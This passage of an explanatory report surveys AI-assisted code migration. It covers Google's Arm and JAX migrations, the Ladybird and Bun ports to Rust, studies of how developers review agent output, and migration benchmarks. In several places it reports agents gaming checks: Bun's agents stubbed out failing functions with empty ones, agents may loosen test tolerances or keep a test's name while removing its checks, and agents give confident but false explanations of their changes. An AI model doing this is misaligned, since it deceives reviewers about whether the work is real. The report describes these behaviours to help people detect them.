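| Build, release and server settings | 33,342 | 27% | about 92% |
| Tools, monitoring, documentation and cleanup | 2,840 | 62% | about 20% |

Google's engineers had expected to spend most of their time on differences in how the two processors behave, but only 1% of the commits changed program code. *At Google, the future is multiarch* (Ranganathan and Dobson, 2025) quotes an engineer who said most of the difficulty was "configs and boring stuff".

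Rule-based programs generated 84% of all commits but only 14% of the changed lines. The line count overstates the remaining work, because 19 simple commits account for about a third of all changed lines. One of them deleted a 57,000-line porting tool that Google no longer used.

One of the main rule-based changes added a single line to each project's release settings so that the build system would also produce an Arm version. Such uniform edits are well suited to central approval, so the migration is only weak evidence that Google could approve AI-written code the same way.

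### Central approval and automatic rollout

Google began with a few of its largest systems, such as the databases Spanner and Bigtable. A small team held weekly meetings with their owners and released each program manually after careful load tests. More than 100,000 packages remained, too many for even one meeting with each team.

For these packages, Google generated the changes automatically, ran the affected tests and asked the owners for approval. Owners refused the changes for about 5% of the first 300 or so packages and 0.6% of the next 600, or roughly four packages. Christopher and colleagues attribute the drop to growing trust in the automation, a careful choice of programs, and messages that answered likely objections in advance.

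In the final phase, Google approved the changes globally and recorded no refusals. Google no longer needed the owners' consent, so the lack of refusals does not show that they agreed. Wright reports that owners can question a large-scale change and appeal to the committee that oversees such changes, but cannot veto it.

Central approval was less risky here than it would have been for Bloomberg's Python changes, because Google had automated the rollout. Its Continuous Health Monitoring Platform, or CHAMP, works as follows:

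1. CHAMP moves a small part of a program's work to Arm machines.
2. It compares crashes, errors and other signs of trouble with those on x86 machines.
3. If the Arm copies look healthy, it gradually moves more of the work.
4. If they do worse, it bars the program from Arm machines, files a bug report for the owners and tries again after 30 days.

A program that fails on Arm can go back to x86, where it still works, so many faults do little damage. In one series of changes, the share of applications approved for Arm on a standard release system rose from 4.8% to 59.6%. CHAMP and the engineers rolled back 1.8% of applications in early testing, 1% after some bug fixes, and less than 0.8% in the final phase.

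These rates include only detected faults. If a program returned a wrong number without crashing or slowing down, CHAMP would probably leave it on Arm. A test would have to catch the error, possibly quite late. *Taming the Variants*, a paper on Google's testing across processor types, explains that the company saves computing time by leaving some tests out of its regular cycles. It runs those tests less often, but still before production.

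### An agent that repairs builds and tests

A program that adds the same line to every project cannot fix an Arm build that fails for an unexpected reason. Google built an AI agent called CogniPort for these cases. It reruns the failed build or test, reads the error, edits the code and tries again until it succeeds or gives up.

To test CogniPort, Christopher and colleagues took 245 old commits that engineers had written without AI, undid each one and asked the agent to repair the resulting failure. It succeeded in 30% of cases. In a December 2026 update, Ranganathan and Dobson report that newer models raised the success rate to 73.5%. They also report that the migration had doubled in size to about 60,000 packages, which account for around 75% of the computing time on Google's servers.

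Christopher and colleagues chose the 245 commits because they could undo each one cleanly and had a build or test to show whether the repair worked, so the sample is not random. Later commits may also have made some of the repairs easier. They call their results "directional" and warn that a wrong repair could pass the tests.

As in Airbnb's migration, a model that edits a test could pass it by weakening it. Suppose a test expects a calculation to return exactly 0.333333, and the Arm version returns 0.333334 because it rounds differently. The right repair is to allow a tiny difference, but an agent could also make the test pass by allowing a difference of 0.1, which would hide real errors later. A trial that checks only whether the test passes would count both repairs as successes, so a reviewer would have to decide whether the allowed difference is reasonable.

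Some faults rarely show up in tests. For example, one part of a program might write a customer's new address and then set a flag to show that the address is ready. On x86, other parts of the program see those two steps in order, but on Arm they may see the flag first and read the old address. This might happen once in millions of runs. Google already used testing tools that expose such timing errors, which helps explain why it ran into fewer of them than expected during the migration.

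CogniPort did worst on timing errors, test settings and performance problems, although the samples were very small. Other tasks that were still hard included writing fast code for Arm's special instructions and working around obscure problems, such as a bug in the Arm compiler. Christopher and colleagues say that AI should not make the changes that assign newly installed hardware.

### Moving YouTube's models to JAX

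Google's move from TensorFlow to JAX, both libraries for building machine-learning models, involves edits that are much less uniform. In TensorFlow, a layer (one stage of a model's calculation) stores its own values, whereas JAX code has to pass those values in and out explicitly. Engineers therefore have to restructure a model to migrate it.

Nikolov, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-agent AI System for Deep Learning Model Migration from TensorFlow to JAX*, describe a system that divides the work between three agents:

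1. A planner breaks the migration into small steps, each with a condition for completing it. A conventional program first finds all the code that the model depends on.
2. An orchestrator passes a few steps at a time to the coder and decides what to do if one fails.
3. A coder writes the JAX code, builds it and runs tests. When it reports that it has finished, the system asks it to check its work again.

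The agents also receive instructions called playbooks. Gemini wrote the YouTube playbook from two models that engineers had migrated by hand, while an engineer reviewed problems caused by differences between the two libraries.

To measure the results, people wrote a checklist of required parts for each of six other YouTube models. An AI judge then checked the JAX code for those parts. It was not given the TensorFlow version, so it had to work out what the new code did instead of comparing it line by line with the old. Unlike Spotify's judge, it only scored the results and did not send the agent back to fix them.

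The full system satisfied an average of 78% of the checklist items, compared with 40% for a single agent without the playbooks, planner or orchestrator. On the two largest models, it satisfied only 65% and 59%.

All the migrated code built successfully, even though the single agent's versions of the largest model satisfied an average of only 9% of that model's checklist. A successful build therefore did not show that the model was complete. The single agent usually reproduced the main structure but often left out loss functions, which measure a model's errors during training, or the rules for weighting the training examples.

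Nikolov and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect checklist score would not guarantee correct code. The coder and the judge both used Gemini 3 Pro, so they could have made the same mistakes in interpreting the code. Experts inspected the migrated models and concluded that the scores were a sound measure of quality, but the paper does not report how often the experts agreed with the judge on individual items.

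### Searching for the largest difference

A checklist can show that a layer is present but not that it produces correct output. According to *Pioneering AI-assisted code migration* (Rogers and Ranganathan, 2026), Google's system also searches for the input that produces the largest difference between the outputs of each old layer and its replacement. Rogers and Ranganathan do not say how many layers the system checked or how large a difference it allowed.

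The technical paper, published two months earlier, does not mention this search. Nikolov and colleagues had used numerical comparisons for small open-source models but found them impractical as the main measure for YouTube's models. Copying the learned values from one library to the other could be as hard as the migration itself, and small rounding differences did not always mean the code was wrong. The coder still wrote and ran its own comparisons where it could.

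To run the search, engineers give both layers the same learned values. If *f* is the old layer and *g* the new one, the error for an input *x* is:

E(x) = |f(x) − g(x)|

The search uses gradient ascent. It starts from some input and calculates the slope of the error, which is how the error changes as the input changes. It then moves the input in the direction that increases the error, and repeats. Machine-learning libraries are well suited to this because they already calculate slopes to reduce a model's errors during training.

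A small example uses a difference that Nikolov and colleagues point out. Batch normalisation is a type of layer that rescales numbers according to their variance, a measure of how widely they are spread. It adds a small constant to the variance so that it never divides by zero. The constant is normally 0.001 in TensorFlow but 0.00001 in Flax, the JAX library that Google uses. If the agent forgets to change it, the two layers multiply their inputs by different amounts for the same variance *v*:

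f(v) = 1/√(v + 0.001)

g(v) = 1/√(v + 0.00001)

| Variance | Old layer | New layer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9995 | 1.0000 | 0.0005 |
| 0.01 | 9.53 | 10.00 | 0.46 |
| 0.0001 | 30.2 | 95.3 | 65.2 |
| 0 | 31.6 | 316.2 | 284.6 |

If a test allowed differences of up to 0.01 to account for rounding, any input with a variance above about 0.14 would pass. Because the error grows as the variance falls, a search starting from a variance of 1 would keep moving towards zero until the difference became obvious. In practice, a value that almost never changes, such as a flag for a rare event, could have a variance that low.

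The search can also get stuck. Another type of layer, leaky ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones. By default, TensorFlow multiplies negative numbers by 0.3, while Flax multiplies them by 0.01. If the search starts at 2, both versions return 2. The error is zero there and at all nearby inputs, so the search has no slope to follow and stops. If it starts at −1, the error is 0.29 and grows as the input becomes more negative.

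Engineers can reduce this problem by starting from many random inputs. If half the possible inputs are negative, ten random starts will almost certainly include a negative one. But if two layers differed on only a thousandth of the possible inputs and matched exactly everywhere else, even 100 random starts would miss the difference about 90% of the time. A real layer may take thousands of numbers at once, which leaves far more combinations to search.

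Finding a large difference therefore proves that the layers are not equivalent. If the search finds none, that is strong evidence that they are equivalent, usually stronger than the same number of random tests would provide, because the search looks for disagreement. But it may still miss a larger difference than any it found.

A proof that two versions of a program behave the same has to cover every input. *Heimdall* (2026) describes a system that attempts such proofs for small programs that run inside the Linux operating system, after a model has translated them from C to Rust. A solver, which analyzes all possible inputs together, searches for one that makes the two versions behave differently. If it finds one, the model uses it to correct the translation. Proving that two versions of a YouTube model with hundreds of layers behave the same would be much harder.

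### What the experts still had to check

Two models can have identical layers and still train differently. The paper by Nikolov and colleagues contains an unintended example. Its sample TensorFlow layer adds a penalty during training to keep some learned values small. The sample JAX version calculates the penalty separately, but halves it for those values and also applies it to others that the original did not penalise. Comparing the layers' outputs would not reveal the mistake, because the penalty affects only training. The sample is an illustration and may not be the agent's work.

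Experts therefore had to review the structure of the new code, look for missing logic and make sure that the model could be trained. The reported speed-up of 6.4 to 8 times includes this work, but it comes from only two models:

| Model | Migration by hand | AI migration, including review and fixes | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | about 16 hours | about 2 hours | 8 times |
| Larger | about 32 hours | about 5 hours | 6.4 times |

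Engineers had already migrated both models by hand. The YouTube playbook also came from two hand-migrated models, and the paper does not say whether they were the same two. If they were, the agents' instructions were based on finished migrations of the models they were tested on, and the speed-up on a new model could be smaller.

Rogers and Ranganathan describe a much larger time saving, from several months of engineering work to a few weeks. The two timed migrations were far shorter than that, so the several months may include work beyond writing and reviewing the code.

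Experts estimated that the system was only 1.7 times faster than working by hand for small open-source models. These models take little time to migrate manually, and somebody still has to read the AI's code, so the time spent on review can cancel out much of the benefit when the original task is easy.

The timings also stop when the model is ready to train. Many of the migrated models were not yet in use, so Nikolov and colleagues could not count subtle errors that appeared later. They expect some models to need further debugging because those models depended on quirks of TensorFlow. *Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle* (2026) describes a more demanding check for models that agents moved from TensorFlow to another library, PyTorch. The system copies the learned values into the new model, runs it, then trains it at full scale and evaluates the results before release. Full-scale training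 could reveal a wrong training penalty that comparing layers would miss, but it takes much more computing power.

### Comparing an entire program with its replacement

Old and new code are easier to compare when both should produce exactly the same output. In early 2026, developers of the Ladybird web browser used AI agents to move part of its JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust. Kling (2026) explains that the new code was deliberately written to follow the old code's patterns, including some that made little sense in Rust, so that both versions would produce identical instructions for the computer.

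Kling, quoted in Willison (2026), says the work took about two weeks and produced 25,000 lines of Rust. The outputs matched exactly, and the developers found no regressions, meaning things that had worked before and no longer did. With exact matching, nobody has to decide how much rounding to allow, but the check covers only the programs that the developers ran through both versions.

A larger port followed in May 2026. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and its creator used AI agents to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) reports that up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude model worked at once and added just over a million lines in 11 days. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, and used a model the company had not yet released.

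Sumner could not have read all of it. Even at 1,000 lines an hour, a person would need about 25 working weeks to read a million lines once. Sumner read the translation guide and "a lot of the code", comparing it with the original, but does not say how much. Three kinds of checking took the place of a full reading:

- Two other copies of Claude reviewed each change. They did not see the author's reasoning, and their instructions were to assume that the code was wrong.
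- Bun's existing tests had to pass on every supported system. On one version of Linux, there were more than 60,000 tests, which made nearly 1.4 million individual checks. They were written in TypeScript, so they could run on the new version without translation.
- Sumner monitored the agents' work and looked for repeated mistakes. When one appeared, Sumner changed the instructions for all the agents instead of correcting the code by hand.

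The third check mattered because the agents took shortcuts, as Spotify's had. When Sumner asked them to make the code compile, some replaced the functions that caused errors with empty ones. Before merging, Sumner also confirmed that the tests were running and that none had been skipped or deleted.

Bun's migration had an advantage over most company migrations because Sumner, who ran it, had also created the original program. Sumner did not have to persuade hundreds of code owners to approve the changes, and knew the old code well enough to choose which parts to read.

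Anthropic began using the new version in its coding tool, Claude Code, in June. Willison confirmed in July that a copy of Claude Code contained it. By then Sumner had listed 19 known regressions, all of which the team had fixed. The new version fixed 128 bugs from the old one.

Most of the regressions came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In one case, the original program added a file to a list inside a check that ran in every version. Rust removes that kind of check from the version users receive, so the new program added the file only in the version developers use for debugging.

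Another regression came from a temporary number that an agent had left in the code. It cut Bun's capacity for storing long file names from 8.4 million to about 270,000, too few for some real projects. The tests and both AI reviewers missed it, even though a comment beside the number described it as a "stand-in". A person searching the new code for unfinished work could have found it without running the program.

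## Interviews and observation: why developers keep the final decision

Sumner had written the old Bun and could therefore choose which parts of the new one to read. Reviewers of company migrations rarely know both the code and the migration as well as Sumner did, and merge rates show only what they decided. Researchers have learned more about how developers decide by watching them review AI-written code and asking them to explain their decisions.

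### Eleven developers and a Java upgrade

*Evaluating Human-AI Partnership for LLM-based Code Migration* (M, Omidvar-Tehrani and Anubhai, 2024) reports an early Amazon study in which researchers watched 11 developers review upgrades from Java 8 to Java 17. The upgrades came from a 2023 preview of the tool behind Amazon's later 79% figure. All the developers knew Java, and eight had done a Java migration before.

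During a 90-minute video call, each developer received the original version of an open-source project and the AI's upgrade of it. The researchers randomly assigned each developer an upgrade that built successfully or one that failed to build, and told them which kind they had. After spending about 20 minutes getting to know the project, the developers had 20 to 40 minutes to review the changes, thinking aloud, and decide whether they would use the code as it was. They could search the web, and they had a list of the steps the tool had taken.

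One of these lists shows how little the tool checked. The tool set the Java version to 17, tried to compile the code and got an error. It then added a version number to each component of Spring Boot, a widely used Java framework, and tried again. This time a testing library was missing. The tool added it, and the code compiled. The migration then counted as complete, although the command the tool used compiles a program without running its tests. P2, the participant who reviewed this upgrade, thought fixing dependencies one by one was the wrong approach.

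### The director and the reviewer

M and colleagues found that developers wanted two roles. One was director, in which they would set preferences before the tool started. P10 wanted the smallest change that would make the project build, while P8 wanted the upgrade to use Java 17's new features as well. Both choices are reasonable but lead to different code, so a tool run without that instruction may produce a correct upgrade that the developer doesn't want.

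Directors could also contribute their experience when they remembered it. P1 recognised an error from an earlier upgrade but had forgotten how to fix it. The researchers suggest that tools should show developers past fixes, because people recognise a solution more easily than they recall one.

Four participants described themselves as reviewers who would inspect, edit and approve the AI's code. P9 expected the AI to write code like "a junior developer", and others compared it to a team member who would make mistakes and learn from corrections. M and colleagues conclude from these comparisons that developers hold AI-written code to the same standard as a colleague's, but nobody in the study reviewed an upgrade written by a person.

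Each participant could imagine holding both roles, but in a company migration the driver usually directs and the owner reviews. An owner who wants P10's minimal change may therefore receive P8's modernisation, and by then can only edit or refuse it. Asking owners to choose between a few options before the tool runs would settle some of these disagreements while that is still easy.

### Four outcomes

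M and colleagues sorted the AI's results into four outcomes and considered what a reviewer needs in each case:

1. **The output is wrong.** The model has invented an answer. The reviewer needs to discover this quickly, before spending an hour debugging it.
2. **The output is correct but incomplete.** The remaining errors can make the whole upgrade look useless. The reviewer needs to know why the tool made each change, with links to sources, to see which parts are worth keeping.
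3. **The output looks correct but does hidden harm.** P8 pointed out that an upgrade could compile and pass its tests while adding a library version with a known security flaw. The reviewer needs a list of the security checks that the code has passed.
4. **The output is correct.** P9 would "still double check everything", so the reviewer needs a faster way to confirm that nothing is wrong.

A reviewer doesn't know at the start which outcome applies, and the build gives only limited help. Code that fails to build may be worthless or nearly finished, and code that builds may be ready to merge or contain a hidden flaw. In both cases, the two possibilities call for opposite decisions.

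### Rejecting a right answer and trusting a wrong one

P9 tried to confirm that the AI had chosen the right version of a library, but found two articles that recommended different versions. "I feel like I am being gaslighted here," P9 said, and stopped reviewing and began the upgrade from scratch. Later in the session, P9 decided that the AI's suggestion had been correct, although incomplete. Five other participants abandoned the AI's work and started again.

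P7 made the opposite mistake. The model had invented part of its answer, but P7 trusted it and spent the session trying to debug the resulting errors. P7 questioned the output only when the interviewer asked why it had seemed so reliable.

The script for every session included a warning that the AI might have made wrong changes. Such a warning gives reviewers reason to be suspicious but doesn't show them where to look. P9 needed a quick way to check one fact. A conventional program can look up whether a library version exists and which Java versions it supports, so neither the developer nor the model should have to guess. Amazon's later tool also ran an application's tests before and after the upgrade, which the participants had wanted.

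Participants were probably too quick to start again in some cases. Amazon estimated that such upgrades took at least two days by hand. If the AI's version had a one-in-four chance of being usable, spending up to four hours checking it would save time on average. The participants gave up much sooner, possibly in part because the session had a time limit, and some projects may have been quick to upgrade.

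Eleven people are too few to show how common either mistake is. Even if they had been a random sample of Java developers, six out of 11 would be consistent with a true share from about 23% to 83%. The researchers also worked for the company that built the tool, which could have made participants more polite, though the published comments are often harsh.

The use of unfamiliar open-source code matters more. It put the participants on an equal footing, but none of them knew the project as an owner would or had to answer for a failure. The study is therefore better evidence of how a driver checks an unfamiliar repository than of how an owner decides whether to merge.

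### Is AI-written code held to the same standard?

Later evidence suggests that many reviewers are stricter with AI-written code than with a colleague's. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (*Plausible Is Not Enough*, 2026) asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries matching questions about pull requests written by people and by AI. About 61% said they needed more evidence to approve an AI's pull request than a person's, 28% said they needed about the same and 11% said they needed less.

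| Answer | Code by a person | Code by AI |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high trust at the start | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Usually approve once tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Usually approve once they can reason through the critical cases themselves | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Block the change if one part remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |

The survey covered pull requests in general, and asking about people and AI side by side may have led respondents to exaggerate the difference. But its sample was much larger than Amazon's, and 78% of respondents had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests.

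The two studies are easier to reconcile if a reviewer can hold AI-written code and a colleague's code to the same standard but know more about the colleague. When judging a person's code, 78% of the respondents considered the author's track record. For AI-written code, the closest equivalent was the expertise of the person who had instructed the AI, which 58% considered. In a migration that person is the driver, so a driver with a good reputation may get changes approved more easily, whatever the model's quality. Wright described a similar effect at Google before language models, when owners barely read changes from engineers they trusted.

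### What overseeing an agent involves

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Twelve used agents every day, and 13 had at least seven years of programming experience. The interviewers asked what the developers did before, during and after an agent's work, and sorted the answers into four kinds of oversight:

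1. **Control in advance.** Developers wrote permanent instruction files and listed actions that the agent must never take, such as deleting certain files.
2. **Joint planning.** They drafted a plan with the agent and divided the task into small pieces. If the agent kept missing the point, some wrote the most important lines themselves.
3. **Monitoring.** They watched the agent work and stopped it if it went wrong. They rarely did this, partly because most tasks on production software took a minute or less.
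4. **Review afterwards.** They read the changes, ran tests and asked for corrections.

Developers directing an agent found it hard to judge how much detail it needed. An agent could give a confident but false account of why it had made a change. Correcting an agent partway through often failed, so some developers stopped it, rewrote the instructions and started again.

Developers found the result difficult to review because they had not written the code. One spent "quite a bit of time" working out how to change something as small as a font size. After each correction, developers also had to reread the whole change, because the agent might have altered other parts. This could take a lot of time in a migration. If a driver improves the instructions and reruns the agent on 50 repositories, even the results the driver had already checked may come back different.

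To save time, the developers used four shortcuts when reviewing:

- They assumed that the agent had followed its plan, and checked the plan instead of the code.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed summaries and the names of functions for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they did not know the subject themselves.

The last shortcut is especially risky in migrations, because the owner may never have used the new library. One developer said that in this situation "I usually will have to trust the model". Another released a feature written in Go, a programming language the developer had not known a month earlier. That developer had first read every line and found that "they looked legit".

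How carefully developers reviewed code depended on what it was for. They let agents work freely on prototypes, but one developer read and approved every line that went into a larger system, and another sometimes checked an agent's code more strictly than a person's. Dhanorkar and colleagues did not study migrations. They work at Microsoft, as did 12 of the 17 developers, and most of the developers used an agent sold by GitHub, which Microsoft owns. The researchers also deliberately chose experienced users with plentiful resources, so less experienced reviewers may rely on the shortcuts even more.

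### Responsibility for failures

Developers often say that they want to approve changes themselves because they will have to answer for them. One of the 448 Microsoft developers surveyed in *You Shall Not Pass!* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026) explained that approving code "puts my name on it". Some respondents in *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025) mentioned legal exposure and expected that people would also have to "review the AI review".

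A better model would cause fewer failures, but somebody would still have to answer for the rest, and the model's supplier is unlikely to do so. Farrag and Saber (2026), in *Where Accountability Lives*, compared the documentation of four coding agents with the contract terms of seven suppliers. The terms of one product, Cursor, make the user responsible for evaluating its suggestions, even though its documentation describes a feature that evaluates code and records an approval itself.

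A company can, however, move responsibility from one employee to another. If the driver's team had to repair whatever its migration broke, including answering calls in the middle of the night, owners would have less reason to insist on approving every change. Owners would gain little if the driver's team took over only the approval and left them to fix the failures.

Reviewers also need to know who is responsible for the code. Rahman and colleagues found that 29% of respondents would pause a review of AI-written code because its ownership was unclear, compared with 15% for code written by a person. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) concludes that the central problem is whether someone has visibly understood and checked the code, not whether AI wrote it. Labelling code as AI-written would not be enough and could make the problem worse. A developer in *What Should I Do?* (2026) feared that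 labels would encourage the excuse "not my fault, AI wrote that!"

The survey at Microsoft complicates this explanation. Choudhuri and colleagues sorted 1,535 answers about different tasks by how much independence developers would give AI. In 74% of them, developers would at most let AI produce work for a person to approve. Developers who felt more responsible for a task were less willing to let AI produce the work at all (odds ratio 0.82, where 1 would mean no relationship). But feeling responsible did not significantly predict whether they would give up final approval.

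Responsibility could still be a common reason for keeping approval, because a reason that almost everyone shares cannot explain why people differ. Developers who enjoyed a task and identified with it were less willing to give up the final decision (odds ratio 0.78), while those who found a task demanding were more willing (1.20). Evidence about code quality is unlikely to persuade developers who want to keep doing work they enjoy.

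Few developers are likely to feel that way about replacing an old date library, so they may give up control of migrations more readily than these surveys suggest. The low number of opt-outs from automatic merging at Spotify fits this explanation.

### Knowledge that the code does not contain

In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 158 respondents explained why AI-written pull requests were harder to approve. The most common reason, given by 41%, was that the AI lacked knowledge of the project, such as earlier technical decisions or business rules.

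Some of this knowledge consists of facts that people could write down, and a better model could use them if it had the right documents. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues called a repository's instruction file "the most important asset". This reason should therefore weaken as companies record more of what their engineers know. A more capable model would help less without those records.

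In other cases, nobody has made the decision yet. Some fields in Spotify's datasets, for example, had no single correct replacement. A model could explain the options and their consequences, but someone with authority over the data would still have to choose. The company could give that authority to the driver, but the driver would then need to learn how each team used the data.

People also learn what code does by reviewing it. The developer who read every line did so partly because colleagues relied on that knowledge in meetings to plan how their systems would connect. If owners stop reading migrated code, they may be less able to judge the next migration. A model that answers questions about the code could replace some of this knowledge, provided the owner knows what to ask.

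### Tests, security and past errors

Developers disagree about how much a passing test proves. P9 in the Amazon study wanted to see test results because, without them, the tool "could turn off all the tests". P5 wanted more than unit tests, including tests of how the upgraded application worked with other systems. Yet many of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed accepted passing tests as proof.

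Part of the disagreement depends on who wrote the tests. One of these developers argued that people could stop reading AI-written code if they reviewed the tests carefully enough to be sure the tests captured everything the software should do. A test that the model wrote or edited offers much less assurance. One of Rahman and colleagues' respondents wrote, "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code."

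Better evidence could remove much of this doubt, especially in migrations, where engineers can compare the new program's output with the old one's, as Ladybird's developers did. Developers in *What Should I Do?* asked that AI cite the code and documents behind its claims and keep its changes small enough to review. Citations help if they let a reviewer check a claim quickly, but if nobody opens them, they only make the change look better supported.

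A conventional program can check every new library against a list of known security flaws, which would address P8's concern about insecure versions. It cannot find unreported flaws or judge whether a particular system can tolerate a risk. Similarly, developers in the Microsoft survey were relatively willing to let AI run security scans but wanted to keep control of the security assessment before a merge.

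Better models should most reduce the distrust that comes from past errors. After a failed upgrade, P11 said they would be "less inclined to use it again". A case study by Alves, Politowski and Montandon (2026), *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents*, shows why such distrust could be reasonable for some tasks and excessive for others. The researchers had an agent move 12 features of a business system from Visual Basic 6, a discontinued language, to C#. The engineer who maintained the system checked whether the new code followed the same rules and stored the same data. The new code matched the old version on 92% of these points for simple features but only 47% for complex ones.

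The agent had the old code and worked without human help. Most of the missing rules were therefore available to it, so a more capable model could probably have kept more of them. But the maintainer had to catalogue 331 rules and database operations by hand to find out what was missing. An owner deciding whether to trust a new model more needs a comparison like this, because a few good results on simple changes are weak evidence of how the model will handle complex ones.

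Experience seems to change attitudes, but slowly. At Microsoft, developers with more AI experience were more willing to give up the final decision. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, people who had reviewed more AI-written pull requests distrusted them only slightly less, and the difference was too small to be reliable. Developers may also keep an opinion they formed while using a much weaker model.

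### How developers use their right to approve

The right to approve a change protects the software only if the reviewer exercises that right. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026 for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Half agreed that, to avoid the time a rewrite would cost, they sometimes accepted code that was partly unclear to them. A similar share, 46%, feared having to answer for code that they only partly understood or no longer considered their own.

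Knowing about the risks did not appear to make people more careful. The survey also covered agents' requests to take actions, such as running a command or opening a file that contains passwords. Among respondents who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely, compared with 43% of those who had not heard of one. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more requests.

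Careful code review did not carry over to these requests either. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, not significantly fewer than the 67% among everyone else. Reviewing actions as well as code matters in migrations because an agent can expose a password while it works and still produce a perfect pull request, and an owner who sees only the finished code cannot notice the exposure.

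These answers describe what people remember and are willing to admit. Wu and colleagues also discarded about two-thirds of the 583 responses, many because people answered suspiciously fast. But respondents had little reason to exaggerate their carelessness, so the true rates could be higher.

*Who Approved This?* (2026), a study of coding agents at a financial-technology start-up, cites research in which most of the AI-generated pull requests had received no human review. In surveys, reviewers say they would block an uncertain change, but at Bloomberg most owners left the migration's pull requests unanswered. An approval shows that someone pressed the button but, as Farrag and Saber point out, it does not record what that person understood.

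A company that requires approval for every change can have less oversight than it appears to have. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with AI-written code. When the researchers asked what would persuade developers to give agents more independence, 66% of the 175 answers mentioned greater reliability, and 59% mentioned being able to see what the agent did, limit what it could do or undo its mistakes. A better model would help with reliability, but the other requests mostly call for conventional software, such as activity logs, access limits and a way to restore the previous version.

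## Controlled tests of migration agents and of the people who review them

Developers might give coding agents more independence if the agents were more reliable, but company records are a poor way to measure reliability. A benchmark gives every agent the same tasks and scores the results the same way, so researchers can count failures that a company might never notice or publish.

### How a benchmark scores a migration

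Most benchmarks score migrated code by whether it builds, whether it passes tests, or how closely it matches a human-written version. The score depends heavily on the choice of measure.

Amazon's *MigrationBench* relies on builds and tests. In its main trial, an agent upgraded 300 Java repositories, chosen to be large and difficult, from Java 8 to Java 17. An upgrade counted as a "minimal migration" if it met four conditions:

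1. The program built and passed its existing tests under Java 17.
2. The compiled files carried Java 17's version number, which showed that the agent had not kept the old compiler settings.
3. The test methods had the same names as before.
4. At least as many tests ran as before.

A "maximal migration" also had to use the latest major version of every library as of November 2024. These results appeared in August 2026, but the agent used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model.

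| Standard | Share of the 300 repositories |
|---|---|
| Compiles for Java 17 | 97.7% |
| Minimal migration | 71.7% |
| Maximal migration, with instructions that mention only Java | 15.3% |
| Maximal migration, with instructions to upgrade libraries and a tool for looking up versions | 53.3% |

Counting only successful compilation would have missed 78 failures. The two maximal scores come from the same model and the same repositories. Adding the instruction to upgrade libraries raised the score from 15.3% to 45.7%, and the lookup tool accounted for the rest of the increase. In the Amazon interviews, P9 abandoned a correct upgrade because of the kind of question this tool resolves.

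OpenRewrite, a conventional rule-based tool for upgrading Java, did much worse on its own, achieving a minimal migration in 16.3% of the repositories. *RepoRescue* (2026) reports similar results for old projects that no longer worked with current software. Rule-based tools repaired 28 of 193 Python repositories and 3 of 122 Java ones.

The score also depends on which repositories are tested. When a conventional program upgraded the libraries before the agent started, the system again scored 53.3% on the 300 difficult repositories, but it scored 72.8% on a broader sample of 283. A company with ordinary Java projects might therefore do better than the main score.

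The tests are a weaker point. Half of the 300 repositories had eight tests or fewer, and where no test runs a piece of code, passing shows only that the code compiles. An agent could also keep a test's name while removing what it checks. *FreshBrew* (2025), another benchmark for Java upgrades, looks for this kind of gaming by measuring how much of the code the tests run, and treats a 5% drop as a warning sign. This measure can miss a weakened test that still runs the same code, as with Airbnb's tests.

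Comparing the result with a person's version doesn't depend on tests, but it may reject a correct edit that looks different. Islam, Jha and colleagues (2025), in *Using LLMs for Library Migration*, reduced this problem by reviewing the mismatches by hand. They had three models from 2024 repeat 314 migrations in which developers had replaced one Python library with another. The best model, GPT-4o, made 94% of the individual changes correctly but completed only 57% of the migrations without a mistake. These figures are consistent because a migration contained about nine changes on average, and nine independent changes, each with a 94% chance of being correct, would all be correct 57% of the time (0.94⁹). Of GPT-4o's migrations that had tests available, 64% passed the same tests as the developer's version.

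### Small programs and large ones

*RepoMod-Bench* (Li, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a harder task, rewriting a whole program in another language. All 21 programs work through a command line or a web interface, so the same tests could run on the old and new versions. The agents could not see the tests. Two of the four agents used Claude Opus 4.5 and two used GPT-5.2. The results date from February 2026.

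| Size of the original program | Programs | Average share of tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 lines | 3 | 91.3% |
| 10,000–50,000 lines | 7 | 66.9% |
| Over 50,000 lines | 11 | 15.3% |

Builds succeeded at least 95% of the time for every agent, so they gave almost no warning of this decline.

The groups differed in more than size, because some of the large programs needed specialist knowledge, such as how to do symbolic algebra. The agents also stopped too soon. One wrote 1,059 lines to replace Hugo, a website generator of 122,000 lines. Each agent had four hours per program but used only 16 to 39 minutes on average, so a system that kept track of the missing parts might have done much better.

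*CodeMeepo* (Habibi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system. It divides a migration into milestones, each with tests that the agents must not edit, and a separate agent checks the new program against the old one for anything missing. In results from October 2026, it passed 1,166 of 1,180 tests on Java programs translated into Python, while an earlier multi-agent system using the same model passed 1,029. These programs were not the ones in *RepoMod-Bench*, so the results do not show that the problem with large programs is solved.

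Habibi and colleagues use the tests an agent writes to help locate faults, but not to decide whether the migration is finished, because the agent can repeat a misunderstanding when it checks its own work.

The share of tests passed is also a poor guide to how much work remains for a reviewer. In one of Li and colleagues' translations, a single counting error made 96% of the tests fail, so correcting it could have fixed most of the failures. A program that passes half its tests might need more work because half its features are missing.

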